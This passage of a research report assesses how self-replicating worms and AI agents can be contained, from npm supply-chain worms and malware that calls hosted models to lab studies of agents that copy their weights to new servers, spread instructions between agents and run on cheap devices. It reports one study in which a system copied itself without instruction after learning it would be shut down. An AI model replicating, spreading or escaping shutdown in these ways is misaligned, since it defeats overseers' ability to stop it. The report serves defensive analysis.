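In June 2018, *New OAuth protections to reduce risk from malicious apps* (Camery, 2018) announced firmer limits on how many new users an application could gain and how fast it could gain them. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out New Measure To Protect Against OAuth Abuse* presents these limits as part of the tightening that followed the worm. They apply to every developer, so they count as general hardening.

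Google currently limits an application that shows the warning to 100 new users over the life of the developer's project, according to its *Manage App Audience* page. The cap never resets, and it applies to applications that ask for sensitive permissions without Google's approval.

This cap would have been very effective against the 2017 worm. All of an application's victims count toward the same limit of 100, however many contacts each has. A worm that doubled every three minutes would reach the cap and stop in about 20 minutes, even if Google had not yet noticed the outbreak.

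The cap protects less well against an application that has passed verification, because it no longer applies to the permissions Google has approved. Each project has its own cap, so the protection also depends on the registration checks. The cap also inconveniences some honest developers, since a hobbyist whose application suddenly becomes popular has to get it verified before the 101st person can use it. Camery wrote that Google had set the first quotas high enough that most developers would notice no change.

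### Shai-Hulud

The package worms that appeared in September 2025 used the permissions of programmers. They spread through npm, a public registry owned by GitHub where programmers publish packages of JavaScript code. Many packages depend on others, so installing one can install hundreds more.

A programmer who installed an infected package ran the worm without knowing it. The worm searched the computer for tokens and passwords. If it found a token that could publish to npm, it added itself to the programmer's own packages and published new versions of them. People who installed those versions ran the worm too.

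GitHub first learned of the Shai-Hulud worm on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Both measures were targeted defences applied at a chokepoint, the registry. GitHub believes the worm could have led to an endless series of attacks if the company and the packages' maintainers had not acted in time. On 23 September CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) to require stronger login checks for all their developers.

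A modified version of the worm appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages with a combined 20 million downloads a week. This version posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, which let outside researchers track it. New repositories were still appearing more than six days later, though much less often, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). Removing a package from the registry stops new installations but doesn't remove copies already on programmers' machines.

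In May 2026, a relative of the worm infected roughly 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). Another wave, called ChainDrop, followed in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appeared on the same day with very different counts, perhaps because researchers were still finding infected packages. The download figures measure the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people would have installed an infected version before its removal.

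By October the blogger Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, considered such outbreaks ordinary.

### How long a token lasts

GitHub also changed the rules for npm tokens, mainly targeting those that lasted for months or years and those that could publish without two-factor authentication, a login check that asks for a second proof of identity, such as a security key. Programmers use tokens that can skip this check so that automated systems can publish with nobody present.

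| Date | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | New publishing tokens last 7 days by default instead of 30, and at most 90 days instead of indefinitely |
| 9 December 2025 | The oldest type of token stops working, logins last two hours, and new packages require two-factor authentication by default |
| 19 May 2026 | All publishing tokens that skip two-factor authentication stop working, and maintainers have to replace them |
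| July 2026 | New version of npm's software no longer runs a package's installation scripts by default |
| Around January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer publish directly |

GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) explains that the October change makes tokens expire sooner so that stolen ones are useful for less time. In the growth equation, this shortens the life of a copy. But it makes little difference to a worm that uses a token as soon as it finds one. In May 2026, attackers published infected versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project in about six minutes, or about seven packages a minute. At that rate, a worm could publish infected versions of 840 packages during a two-hour login, if the programmer had that many and no further check was required.

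Short lifetimes help more against tokens that attackers keep for later. GitHub planned to revoke the oldest type of npm token, which never had to expire, on 19 November 2025 (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025), but did so on 9 December (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). The second Shai-Hulud wave began between these dates. It is unclear how much an earlier cut-off would have reduced the outbreak, because the worm could also use newer tokens.

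The TanStack attackers used permissions that the project had already given to its automated build system, according to InfoQ (2026). They did not steal any npm tokens. GitHub had been encouraging projects to publish through such systems, with credentials that last only for one job, because this leaves no long-lived token to steal. But a program running inside the build system can still use those credentials while they are valid. Hartman notes that the infected packages carried valid certificates of origin. The certificates correctly named the system that had built the packages, but the attackers controlled that system.

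Requiring a person to approve each release would slow such a worm much more than shortening token lifetimes would. GitHub introduced this as an option in May 2026. An automated system can prepare a new version, but the public can't install it until a maintainer passes a two-factor check. Projects have to switch the option on, so it doesn't yet protect those that keep the default settings. It would also fail if maintainers approved releases as readily as users of coding agents approve permission requests.

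Other new defaults delay an infection. GitHub now locks the most widely used npm accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the real owner time to object. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits until a new version is three days old, except for security fixes. Researchers found the TanStack infection in about 20 minutes, well within a three-day wait. Dependabot's delay does not protect people who install packages directly.

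GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 would no longer run installation scripts unless the user allowed them. Many popular packages need these scripts, which is probably why npm ran them automatically for so long. ChainDrop spread about a month after the announcement. Trent describes the 2026 worms as starting from installation scripts, so their victims had probably either not upgraded or allowed the scripts to run. As with AutoRun, a safer default in new software does not protect people who keep the old version.

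### When cancelling a token does harm

Cancelling tokens also interrupts legitimate work. After npm reset tokens that bypass two-factor authentication on 19 May, some projects could not publish automatically until their maintainers set up new credentials, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. GitHub made a narrower change at the end of July. These tokens can still publish for now, but can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). A thief therefore can't use a stolen token to take over the account.

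*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October 2026 variant of the worm that deletes the user's files if somebody cancels a stolen GitHub token. Security teams normally cancel stolen credentials before cleaning the machine. With this variant, they have to clean or disconnect the machine first, which gives the thief more time to use the token. The article is this report's only source for this claim, and it appeared on a small site.

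The same variant looked for the settings of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and for AWS credentials. Such credentials can be sold, but a self-replicating program that relies on a hosted model also needs them to keep running.

### Malware that depends on a model service

In 2025, researchers found the first malicious programs that send requests to a language model while they run. Each contains an API key, a token that identifies a customer of a model company. If the company cancels the key, it refuses the program's requests.

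In September 2025, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reported that it had searched for such programs by looking for model companies' keys in a year's worth of files submitted to a malware-scanning service. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were not malicious, and many probably came from developers who had left a key in their software by mistake. A key inside a program is therefore a useful clue but weak evidence of bad intent.

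One of the malicious programs, which SentinelLABS named MalTerminal, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate harmful code. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The program relied on an interface that OpenAI had marked for retirement in November 2023. Retiring an old interface is routine maintenance, but it disables every program that still depends on it, much as Univac's new file tables disabled ANIMAL. A malicious program that stopped working for this reason would be a case of incidental containment.

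In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described several more programs, including PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian government hackers had used against targets in Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL got the commands it ran from a published model by the Chinese company Alibaba, through a Hugging Face service. Google thought it probably used stolen keys. SentinelLABS counted 284 keys in samples of the malware, so cancelling one would not have been enough to stop it. But all the keys were for the same service, so Hugging Face could cancel them all.

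Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its code and tried to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network folders. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not yet break into a network, and disabled the accounts and other resources connected with it. The copying did not require Gemini, so without a key the program might have kept spreading in an unchanging form that antivirus tools could recognise more easily. Cancelling a key fully disables a program only if it needs the model for every important step. The replicating agents described earlier do, because each of their actions depends on the model's output.

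Cancelling a key also requires someone to notice the misuse. Google and SentinelLABS had samples of the malware to study, but the thieves who used METR's stolen key went undetected for weeks.

### What a model account can spend

Model companies also limit what each customer can spend. The table gives the limits that three of them published in 2025 for customers who pay by usage.

| Company | Lowest paid level | Highest standard level | Proof of identity |
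|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 a month, after a first payment of $5 | $200,000 a month, after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days | Government ID for some advanced models |
| Anthropic | $100 a month, after buying $5 of credit | $5,000 a month, after buying $400 of credit | Usually a phone number |
| Google (Gemini) | No standard monthly cap | No standard monthly cap, but higher request limits after spending $1,000 and waiting 30 days | Payment details |

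The lower caps tightly limit an agent that starts many others. The child tasks in the $78,000 Codex case averaged about $94 each, so a $100 cap on a new account would have allowed only one. OpenAI's highest level is much looser, at about $270 an hour around the clock, which is roughly what the DN42 agent spent. Customers move up the levels as they pay more, so an agent that earns or steals money can gradually raise its own limit.

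OpenAI and Anthropic count usage across a whole organisation, so copies in one account share its limit even if each has its own key. Many customers also pay in advance, and their requests fail once the credit runs out. This contains the copies better than a cloud bill that arrives a day late, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring government identification before giving organisations access to certain advanced models. One person's ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an agent with a single valid ID could verify about four new organisations a year. OpenAI introduced the rule to reduce misuse of its models, so any effect on replicating agents is incidental. Older models and published models remain available without this check.

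### Subscriptions that stopped covering outside agents

Many people run agents through a flat monthly subscription, which can cost much less than paying by usage. In 2026 some companies stopped allowing this for other developers' agent software. Anthropic began blocking such software from using Claude subscriptions in January. In February Google restricted some subscribers for connecting one of its coding tools to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and through messaging apps. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in tools such as OpenClaw.

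The companies restricted outside agents mainly because of capacity and cost. Anthropic said it had not designed its subscriptions for how heavily these tools used them. Any effect on runaway agents would have been a side effect. No published figures show how many agents stopped running because of the restriction, and it is not known to have ended any outbreak.

The change did not cut these agents off from the models, because their owners could switch to paying by usage. Each extra copy then costs money, which gives owners more reason to notice a runaway agent and stop it. But paying by usage also removes the fixed monthly allowance that stopped several runaway Codex sessions, so an agent that would have run out can run up a bill instead. The switch therefore contains runaway agents better only if the owner pays in advance or sets a spending cap.

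### Agents that copy only their files

In early 2026, people who study AI risk began to discuss "personality self-replicators". An OpenClaw agent keeps its character, instructions and memories in a few text files, and the rest of the program is a free download. To reproduce, such an agent would need to copy only the text files to another machine and give the new copy access to a hosted model.

Agents of this kind could therefore appear before models can copy their own weights. People who worry about them argue that the agents are built to solve problems, so they may try to work around obstacles to spreading. They also argue that the agents can alter their own files, and that altered versions that spread more successfully would become more common. An early proponent of the argument nevertheless put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 at less than 20 percent.

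The main reason for optimism about containing self-replicating agents was that only a few companies sold models good enough for long tasks. If those companies recognised the agents and closed their accounts, every copy would stop. Sceptics of the threat added that the best models were expensive to run and tended to ask permission before doing anything important.

*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a conventional attack that installed agent software on users' machines without their consent. The attacker altered a release of Cline, a coding assistant, so that it also installed OpenClaw, and about 4,000 users received it before anyone noticed. The attacker seems to have given the agents no particular instructions, and they did not spread further. Lemmer-Webber predicted that an AI worm would soon spread through open-source projects using credentials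 it found on programmers' machines. The later Shai-Hulud worms did spread that way, but Trent describes them as running a fixed series of steps, with no language model choosing them.

The argument that a few companies could stop such agents has weakened as published models have improved. In March 2026, one sceptic expected published models to match that month's best private models within six to nine months. Most of that time has now passed, and the best published models are only months behind the private ones. An agent that loses its account with one company could probably switch to a published model nearly as good as the one its designers intended it to use.

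Most people still use published models through a hosting company, because running a large one takes several GPUs, which new cloud accounts usually can't rent. Each host can close a customer's account, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But many companies offer the same model, so stopping an agent would require them to share information and act together. A replicator that depended on hosted models would be harder to stop than assumed in the original argument, though still easier than one that runs its own model.

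If all the copies of a program use one stolen key, their combined usage is easy to notice, and the company can stop them by cancelling that key. The copies are harder to stop when each uses a key from the machine it has reached, because its requests are mixed with those of a legitimate customer, and closing the account would also cut off that customer. Cancelling only the key is less drastic, but the victim then has to replace it in every program that uses it, as npm's maintainers did in May.

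Companies would also have trouble recognising the agents. A replicating agent might rent servers, create accounts and copy files, but so does ordinary software that installs itself on many machines. It might run all night without human input, but many customers pay for software that does this. A company can read the instructions sent with each request, and copies of one agent would at first send almost the same text. However, many legitimate owners start from the same public templates, so matching text alone doesn't justify suspending a customer.

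### What happened to a message passed between agents

In *AgentWorm*, first released as *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of how instructions spread among OpenClaw agents. They ran agents on an isolated network and tested whether a message could persist in one agent and make it pass the message on. A trial succeeded only if the message survived a restart, made the agent carry out a test action, and spread again. Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63 percent succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 percent for the most resistant model to 84 percent for the least resistant.

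An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and the first attempt succeeded 46 percent of the time on average. The study's projections assume that each infected agent meets five others before anyone cleans it. Under that assumption, a limit of one attempt per contact would lower the reproduction number from about 3.1 to 2.3, which would slow the spread but not stop it. The success rate would have to be below 20 percent to bring the number under 1. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because messages compete for attention and people may notice strange requests.

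A separate test tracked the message through chains of up to five agents. When the message was passed along unchanged, up to 96 percent of the steps that followed a successful step also succeeded. When each model had to write the message out again, the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative, and the rate fell to 74 percent. At those rates, the chance of five successes in a row is about 82 percent for the unchanged message and 22 percent for the rewritten one.

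This weakening shortens a single chain but may not end an outbreak. An agent that contacts five others with a 74 percent success rate still infects more than three of them on average. If the success rate kept falling with every step, the spread would eventually stop, but five steps are too few to show whether that happens.

To stop this worm, model companies would have had to recognise its message in requests and block it, which is harder when models keep rewording it. Closing one account would not have been enough, because each agent would normally use its owner's account. All five models in the study also have published weights, so no single company controls access to them.

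An optional sandbox on the owner's machine worked much better. OpenClaw's sandbox is an isolated area where an agent can work without making lasting changes to the rest of the computer. With it on, the attack failed in every trial because the agent could not permanently change its own instructions. A different setting, which restricted the commands an agent could run, blocked the test action, but the message could still spread at nearly its usual rate. Warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attack's overall success rate with four of the models from 65 to 37 percent.

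The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners have to opt out. None of the 82 readable configuration files they found on GitHub had it on, but only 14 came from active deployments, so the sample may not represent OpenClaw's roughly 40,000 active installations. The researchers also want the marketplace for OpenClaw skills to review packages before publication, verify their publishers, and limit what each package may do.

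Some owners would turn the sandbox off, since it also discards changes they want an agent to keep. Others have already given up on stricter settings because of the effort. One told OpenClaw's developers that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to a looser setting.

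## Agents that carry their own model

Closing accounts can't stop a weight-based replicator, because it carries its own model. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested mainly published models, because a company could stop an agent running on its private model, and the agent's copies, by shutting down the server. Their definition of self-replication requires a copy that can keep working without the original.

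The limits that remain are memory, processor speed, the time it takes to move the files, divisions in the network and the owner's attention.

The largest private models are too big to spread this way. Some have more than 5 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to an estimate in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Models of that size have to run in data centres. Most of the models in the tests below are at least 40 times smaller.

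### When the agent already has access

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues reported the simplest kind of test, in which they gave 32 models the same agent software and asked each one to create a working copy of itself on a device it could already access. Each model had ten trials, with no human help and no instructions on how to copy itself. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent software were both running on the new device and answering requests.

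Eleven of the 32 systems managed this. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise because each model had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 40 percent. The devices were isolated environments on a physical server, so the files probably never had to cross a slow or crowded network.

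Pan and colleagues also tried target devices with missing software, restricted network access and too little disk space. They report some successful copies, even though such common problems might be expected to stop copying by accident.

Their test covered the whole process. RepliBench tests the component tasks separately, and AISI, the British institute behind it, does not claim that a model able to do all of them could necessarily replicate.

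### Moving 119 gigabytes

Air and colleagues (May 2026) also required each agent to break into a server, through a flaw the researchers had planted, before installing a model there and checking that it responded. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72 and 15 percent.

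Both of these private models installed a published model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful had 27 billion parameters and did so in 33 percent of attempts on a single GPU.

The table follows the runs in which the model did not refuse.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Moved the files | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
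| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took control of the server every time but usually failed to move the files. Opus 4.5 moved them in most runs but then had trouble getting the model to work. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, usually managed both. The size of the files and the difficulty of installation had been an accidental barrier, at least for these models, and it nearly disappeared within a year. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this rapid improvement the study's most important finding.

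The copied files are about 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If the transfer alone took an hour, the connection carried about 260 megabits a second. A connection a tenth as fast would have needed ten hours. Some of the Qwen models' attempts failed because a transfer timed out.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They set up four GPU servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent on the first. It installed a copy on the second server, that copy installed one on the third, and the copy on the third installed one on the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

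That chain was a single demonstration. In repeated laboratory tests with the larger Qwen model, again excluding refusals, 19 percent of first steps succeeded, as did 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps. The servers had different flaws at each step, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that later copies were less capable.

At a success rate of 9 percent, a copy would have to attack at least 12 suitable servers before it was removed to produce more than one successor on average. At 33 percent, four would be enough. But a suitable server needs both a flaw the agent can exploit and GPUs with enough memory, and few servers on the public internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main bottleneck. They told each agent which server to attack, so their success rates don't include the search.

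### A week on an invented company's network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues reported on a worm that had to navigate a network on its own. They released it 15 times, for a week each time, on the network of an invented company with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4.

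The program took about five days to reach half of the network. At first it gained a steady three or four machines a day instead of doubling, and it slowed down later because most of the remaining targets were difficult. The first version of Code Red also grew linearly, because its copies repeated one another's attempts. This program's copies divided the targets among themselves, so something else must have held them back. They may have been limited by sharing a single pool of GPUs.

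The shared pool was a simplification that let the researchers run several test networks at once on 30 GPUs, so the main runs didn't test whether the worm could set up its model on a newly infected machine. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the worm might spread more slowly than in the main runs if an attacker started with a single GPU.

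The model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with such a GPU, probably a larger share than in most offices. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs were shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory. That estimate is compatible with Air and colleagues' view that suitable servers are scarce on the public internet, because many GPUs are inside private networks.

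The worm took over a machine in only 44 percent of attempts, but other copies kept retrying the difficult machines. Limits on repeated failed logins would hinder some of these retries, but not attacks that don't involve logging in.

Patches may be less effective against a worm like this than against earlier ones. Code Red could not infect a machine once its owner had fixed one flaw, but Guan and colleagues' worm could choose among many flaws and read about new ones. It gained full control in 61 percent of its attempts on three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training. General limits such as firewalls and divided networks therefore become more important.

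The researchers' precautions provide some evidence that such limits can work. After failures, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers put their controls on the host computers, outside the virtual machines it could take over. The hosts blocked all outgoing traffic that was not specifically allowed, and the worm never left the laboratory. This containment was deliberate and had several layers, but the traffic block works much like an ordinary firewall default. Location also matters for limits that contain a worm only by accident. A process cap on an infected machine is of little use if the worm has administrator rights and can change it, but a limit on a separate router can still hold.

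### Fifteen television boxes

GPUs were the scarcest resource the worms in these tests needed. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a replicator could run without one. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each ran one piece of it.

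The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in 43 minutes, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, got about 5.2 tokens a second from a model of the same size on a single 13-year-old server that cost less than six of the boxes. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much speed a model loses when it is spread over many weak devices.

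Guan and colleagues' worm called its model hundreds of times for each target. On the television boxes, generating even 300 answers of 100 tokens each would take 21 hours, not counting the time to process the prompts. This helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double.

On a single small device, memory is the tighter limit. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) installed a model with 1 billion parameters on a home-automation board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second while the board kept doing its normal job. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 to spare. The small model passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two it failed, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices.

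Zhou and Freeman also tested a model with 9 billion parameters, which got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Another test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off by a firewall. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server.

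None of the smaller published models completed the process. Those with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Such a model would still be too large for one television box unless designers also make small models smaller.

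Agents that carry their own model can already run on less powerful hardware than before, but much more slowly. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) described an earlier malware prototype that used a language model on the victim's own computer. Its developer said it would work only on powerful desktops and a new class of PCs with AI chips.

### Switching off the copies

When an agent carries its own model, no model provider can cut it off, so somebody has to find and disable every copy. That was easy in the experiments. Three cloud companies supplied the four servers in Air and colleagues' chain and could have ended it by switching them off. It would be far harder with thousands of machines that belong to different people, many of whom don't know they have a copy.

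Some partial chokepoints remain. The small devices in Guan and colleagues' network relied on infected machines with GPUs to run the model. If a defender disconnected one of those machines, the others took over its work, but disconnecting all of them would have left the small devices without it. Defenders would also have to stop surviving copies of the worm from reinfecting cleaned machines.

Download sites are another possible chokepoint. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the model's files from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Hugging Face could refuse such downloads or notice a sudden rise in them. Neither measure would affect copies that already had the files, and most of the successful runs did not use the site.

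Splitting a model across several devices can make it less reliable. Each of the 15 television boxes held a necessary piece, so the model would presumably stop if somebody unplugged one, even without knowing about the agent. If each box were available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available together only 46 percent of the time.

Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off. They are describing a future program, because the one in their copying test depended on the server that ran GLM-5.2. Saxton quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

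### Days instead of seconds

The published speeds cover an enormous range, but they measure different things.

| Program | Speed | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Public internet, 2003 |
| Code Red | Doubled about every 23 minutes at first | Public internet, 2001 |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | One copy about every 54 minutes | One chain of three prepared servers |
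| Worm on the company network | Half of 33 machines in about five days | Closed test network |
| Replicator on household devices | Expected to double in days | Forecast |

The figure for the Qwen agent comes from one successful chain, in which the agent never had to search for a server, and most attempts in the wider study failed, so the figure is not a doubling time.

If the replicator on household devices doubled every three days, it would take about 60 days to grow from one copy to a million. With that many targets available, Code Red would have taken less than eight hours at its early rate, and Slammer about three minutes.

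Researchers disagree about how much this slowness would help. Guan and colleagues say it gives defenders more time to detect and respond than they had against earlier worms, although faster hardware and more efficient models will shorten that time. Air and colleagues stress that an agent can copy itself in an hour, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 Mandiant report.

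The growth equation can be used to compare the two. A replicator that doubles every three days when nobody removes it dies out only if copies last less than 4.3 days on average. If they last ten days, each one produces about 2.3 others, and the outbreak grows. A replicator that takes longer than a week to double would die out even if its copies lasted ten days. A replicator with a doubling time of "days" could therefore either spread or die out.

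Ten days is also an optimistic figure for household devices. It covers the time to detect an intruder, not to remove it, and it comes from companies, some of which employ people to look for intruders. Hardly anyone monitors a television box. A slow replicator could survive for years on cheap boxes that nobody updates, as Code Red did on neglected computers.

An agent that spreads slowly can also avoid the attention that Slammer and the Google Docs worm attracted. If it spends hours planning each attack, it may make too few connections to trigger a limit like the virus throttle.

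But these agents may be noticeable. They move large files, keep processors busy and start new services, all of which Air and colleagues list as possible warning signs. The two GPUs that the larger Qwen model needs cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so their owner has a reason to check what they are doing. By contrast, an owner could easily miss the small model on Saxton's board, where its only obvious effect was to raise the temperature from 54 to 68 degrees.

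Slowness therefore helps most where somebody is already watching, such as at a company that tracks its GPU use. On household devices, it may mainly delay when anyone notices a problem.

A slow replicator might also improve as it spreads. Nolan reports that when Zhou and Freeman let small models leave notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The growth equation assumes a constant success rate. If a limit initially held the reproduction number to 0.7, an improvement of that size could raise it to 1.3, and the limit would no longer contain the outbreak.

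### What the test networks left out

All four studies made replication easier than it would normally be. The table lists the main simplifications. Endpoint monitoring is software that checks a computer for suspicious behaviour, and segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only some of the others.

| Study | Ordinary defences that were absent | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
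| Pan and colleagues | Not a test of defences | Access to the target device |
| Air and colleagues | Web firewalls, rate limits, intrusion detection, endpoint monitoring | The target's name, an easy flaw, and login details stored on the target |
| Guan and colleagues | Antivirus, endpoint monitoring, active firewalls, segmentation | A flaw on every machine, and tools for installing copies |
| Zhou and Freeman | A login on the devices' debugging port | A separate server for the directing model |

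The results therefore can't show how much these defences would have slowed the agents. Air and colleagues' list includes rate limits, so their success rates are not evidence that agents can overcome such limits. Guan and colleagues call their undivided network a worst case because every machine could reach every other, but they didn't measure how much dividing it would have helped.

The open debugging port resembles the sendmail option that let in the Morris worm. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that, because their port was open, the result is an upper bound on success with real devices. The imitation devices also shared a network. Real television boxes are mostly in different homes, behind separate routers, so an agent in one home could not simply connect to a box in another.

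Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentioned the missing security steps, and critics gave them much more weight. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the work as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

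Kurtzer's objection about the login is the most damaging, because it concerns a barrier that could stop an agent altogether. The instruction to spread matters less if the worry is somebody deliberately releasing such an agent, as Morris released his worm, and much more if the worry is an AI system that starts copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues say that they measured whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to, and that the British institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Pan and colleagues did report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, but in a scenario built to make it aware that people intended to shut it down.

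Air and colleagues also accept that their servers were easy targets. They answer that other research shows models getting better at breaking into systems, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the worm's reasoning, so they removed defences that would have obscured it. They argue that the limitations don't affect their central finding, that a worm can reason about its targets, copy itself and run on stolen computing power. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't support using their five-day figure as a forecast for a well-defended company, or even for one that keeps the usual firewall settings.

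File size and load also give sceptics some reason for doubt. Somebody should notice when 119 gigabytes leave a server or an expensive GPU is suddenly busy, just as administrators in 1988 noticed their overloaded machines. Air and colleagues respond that large transfers and new model services are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have suitable GPUs. A company with one rarely used GPU server would have a much better chance of spotting the copy.

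The objection about file size is weaker for smaller models, but they have been less reliable at the whole task. Saxton's model took up only 768 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger Qwen model's files, and it could not keep to a list of three devices. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is a partial exception. It replicated more often than the larger one in Air and colleagues' tests, and they consider it small enough for a high-end consumer GPU. Its files were also easier to handle, and it got them to the new server in all 27 runs in which it found them.
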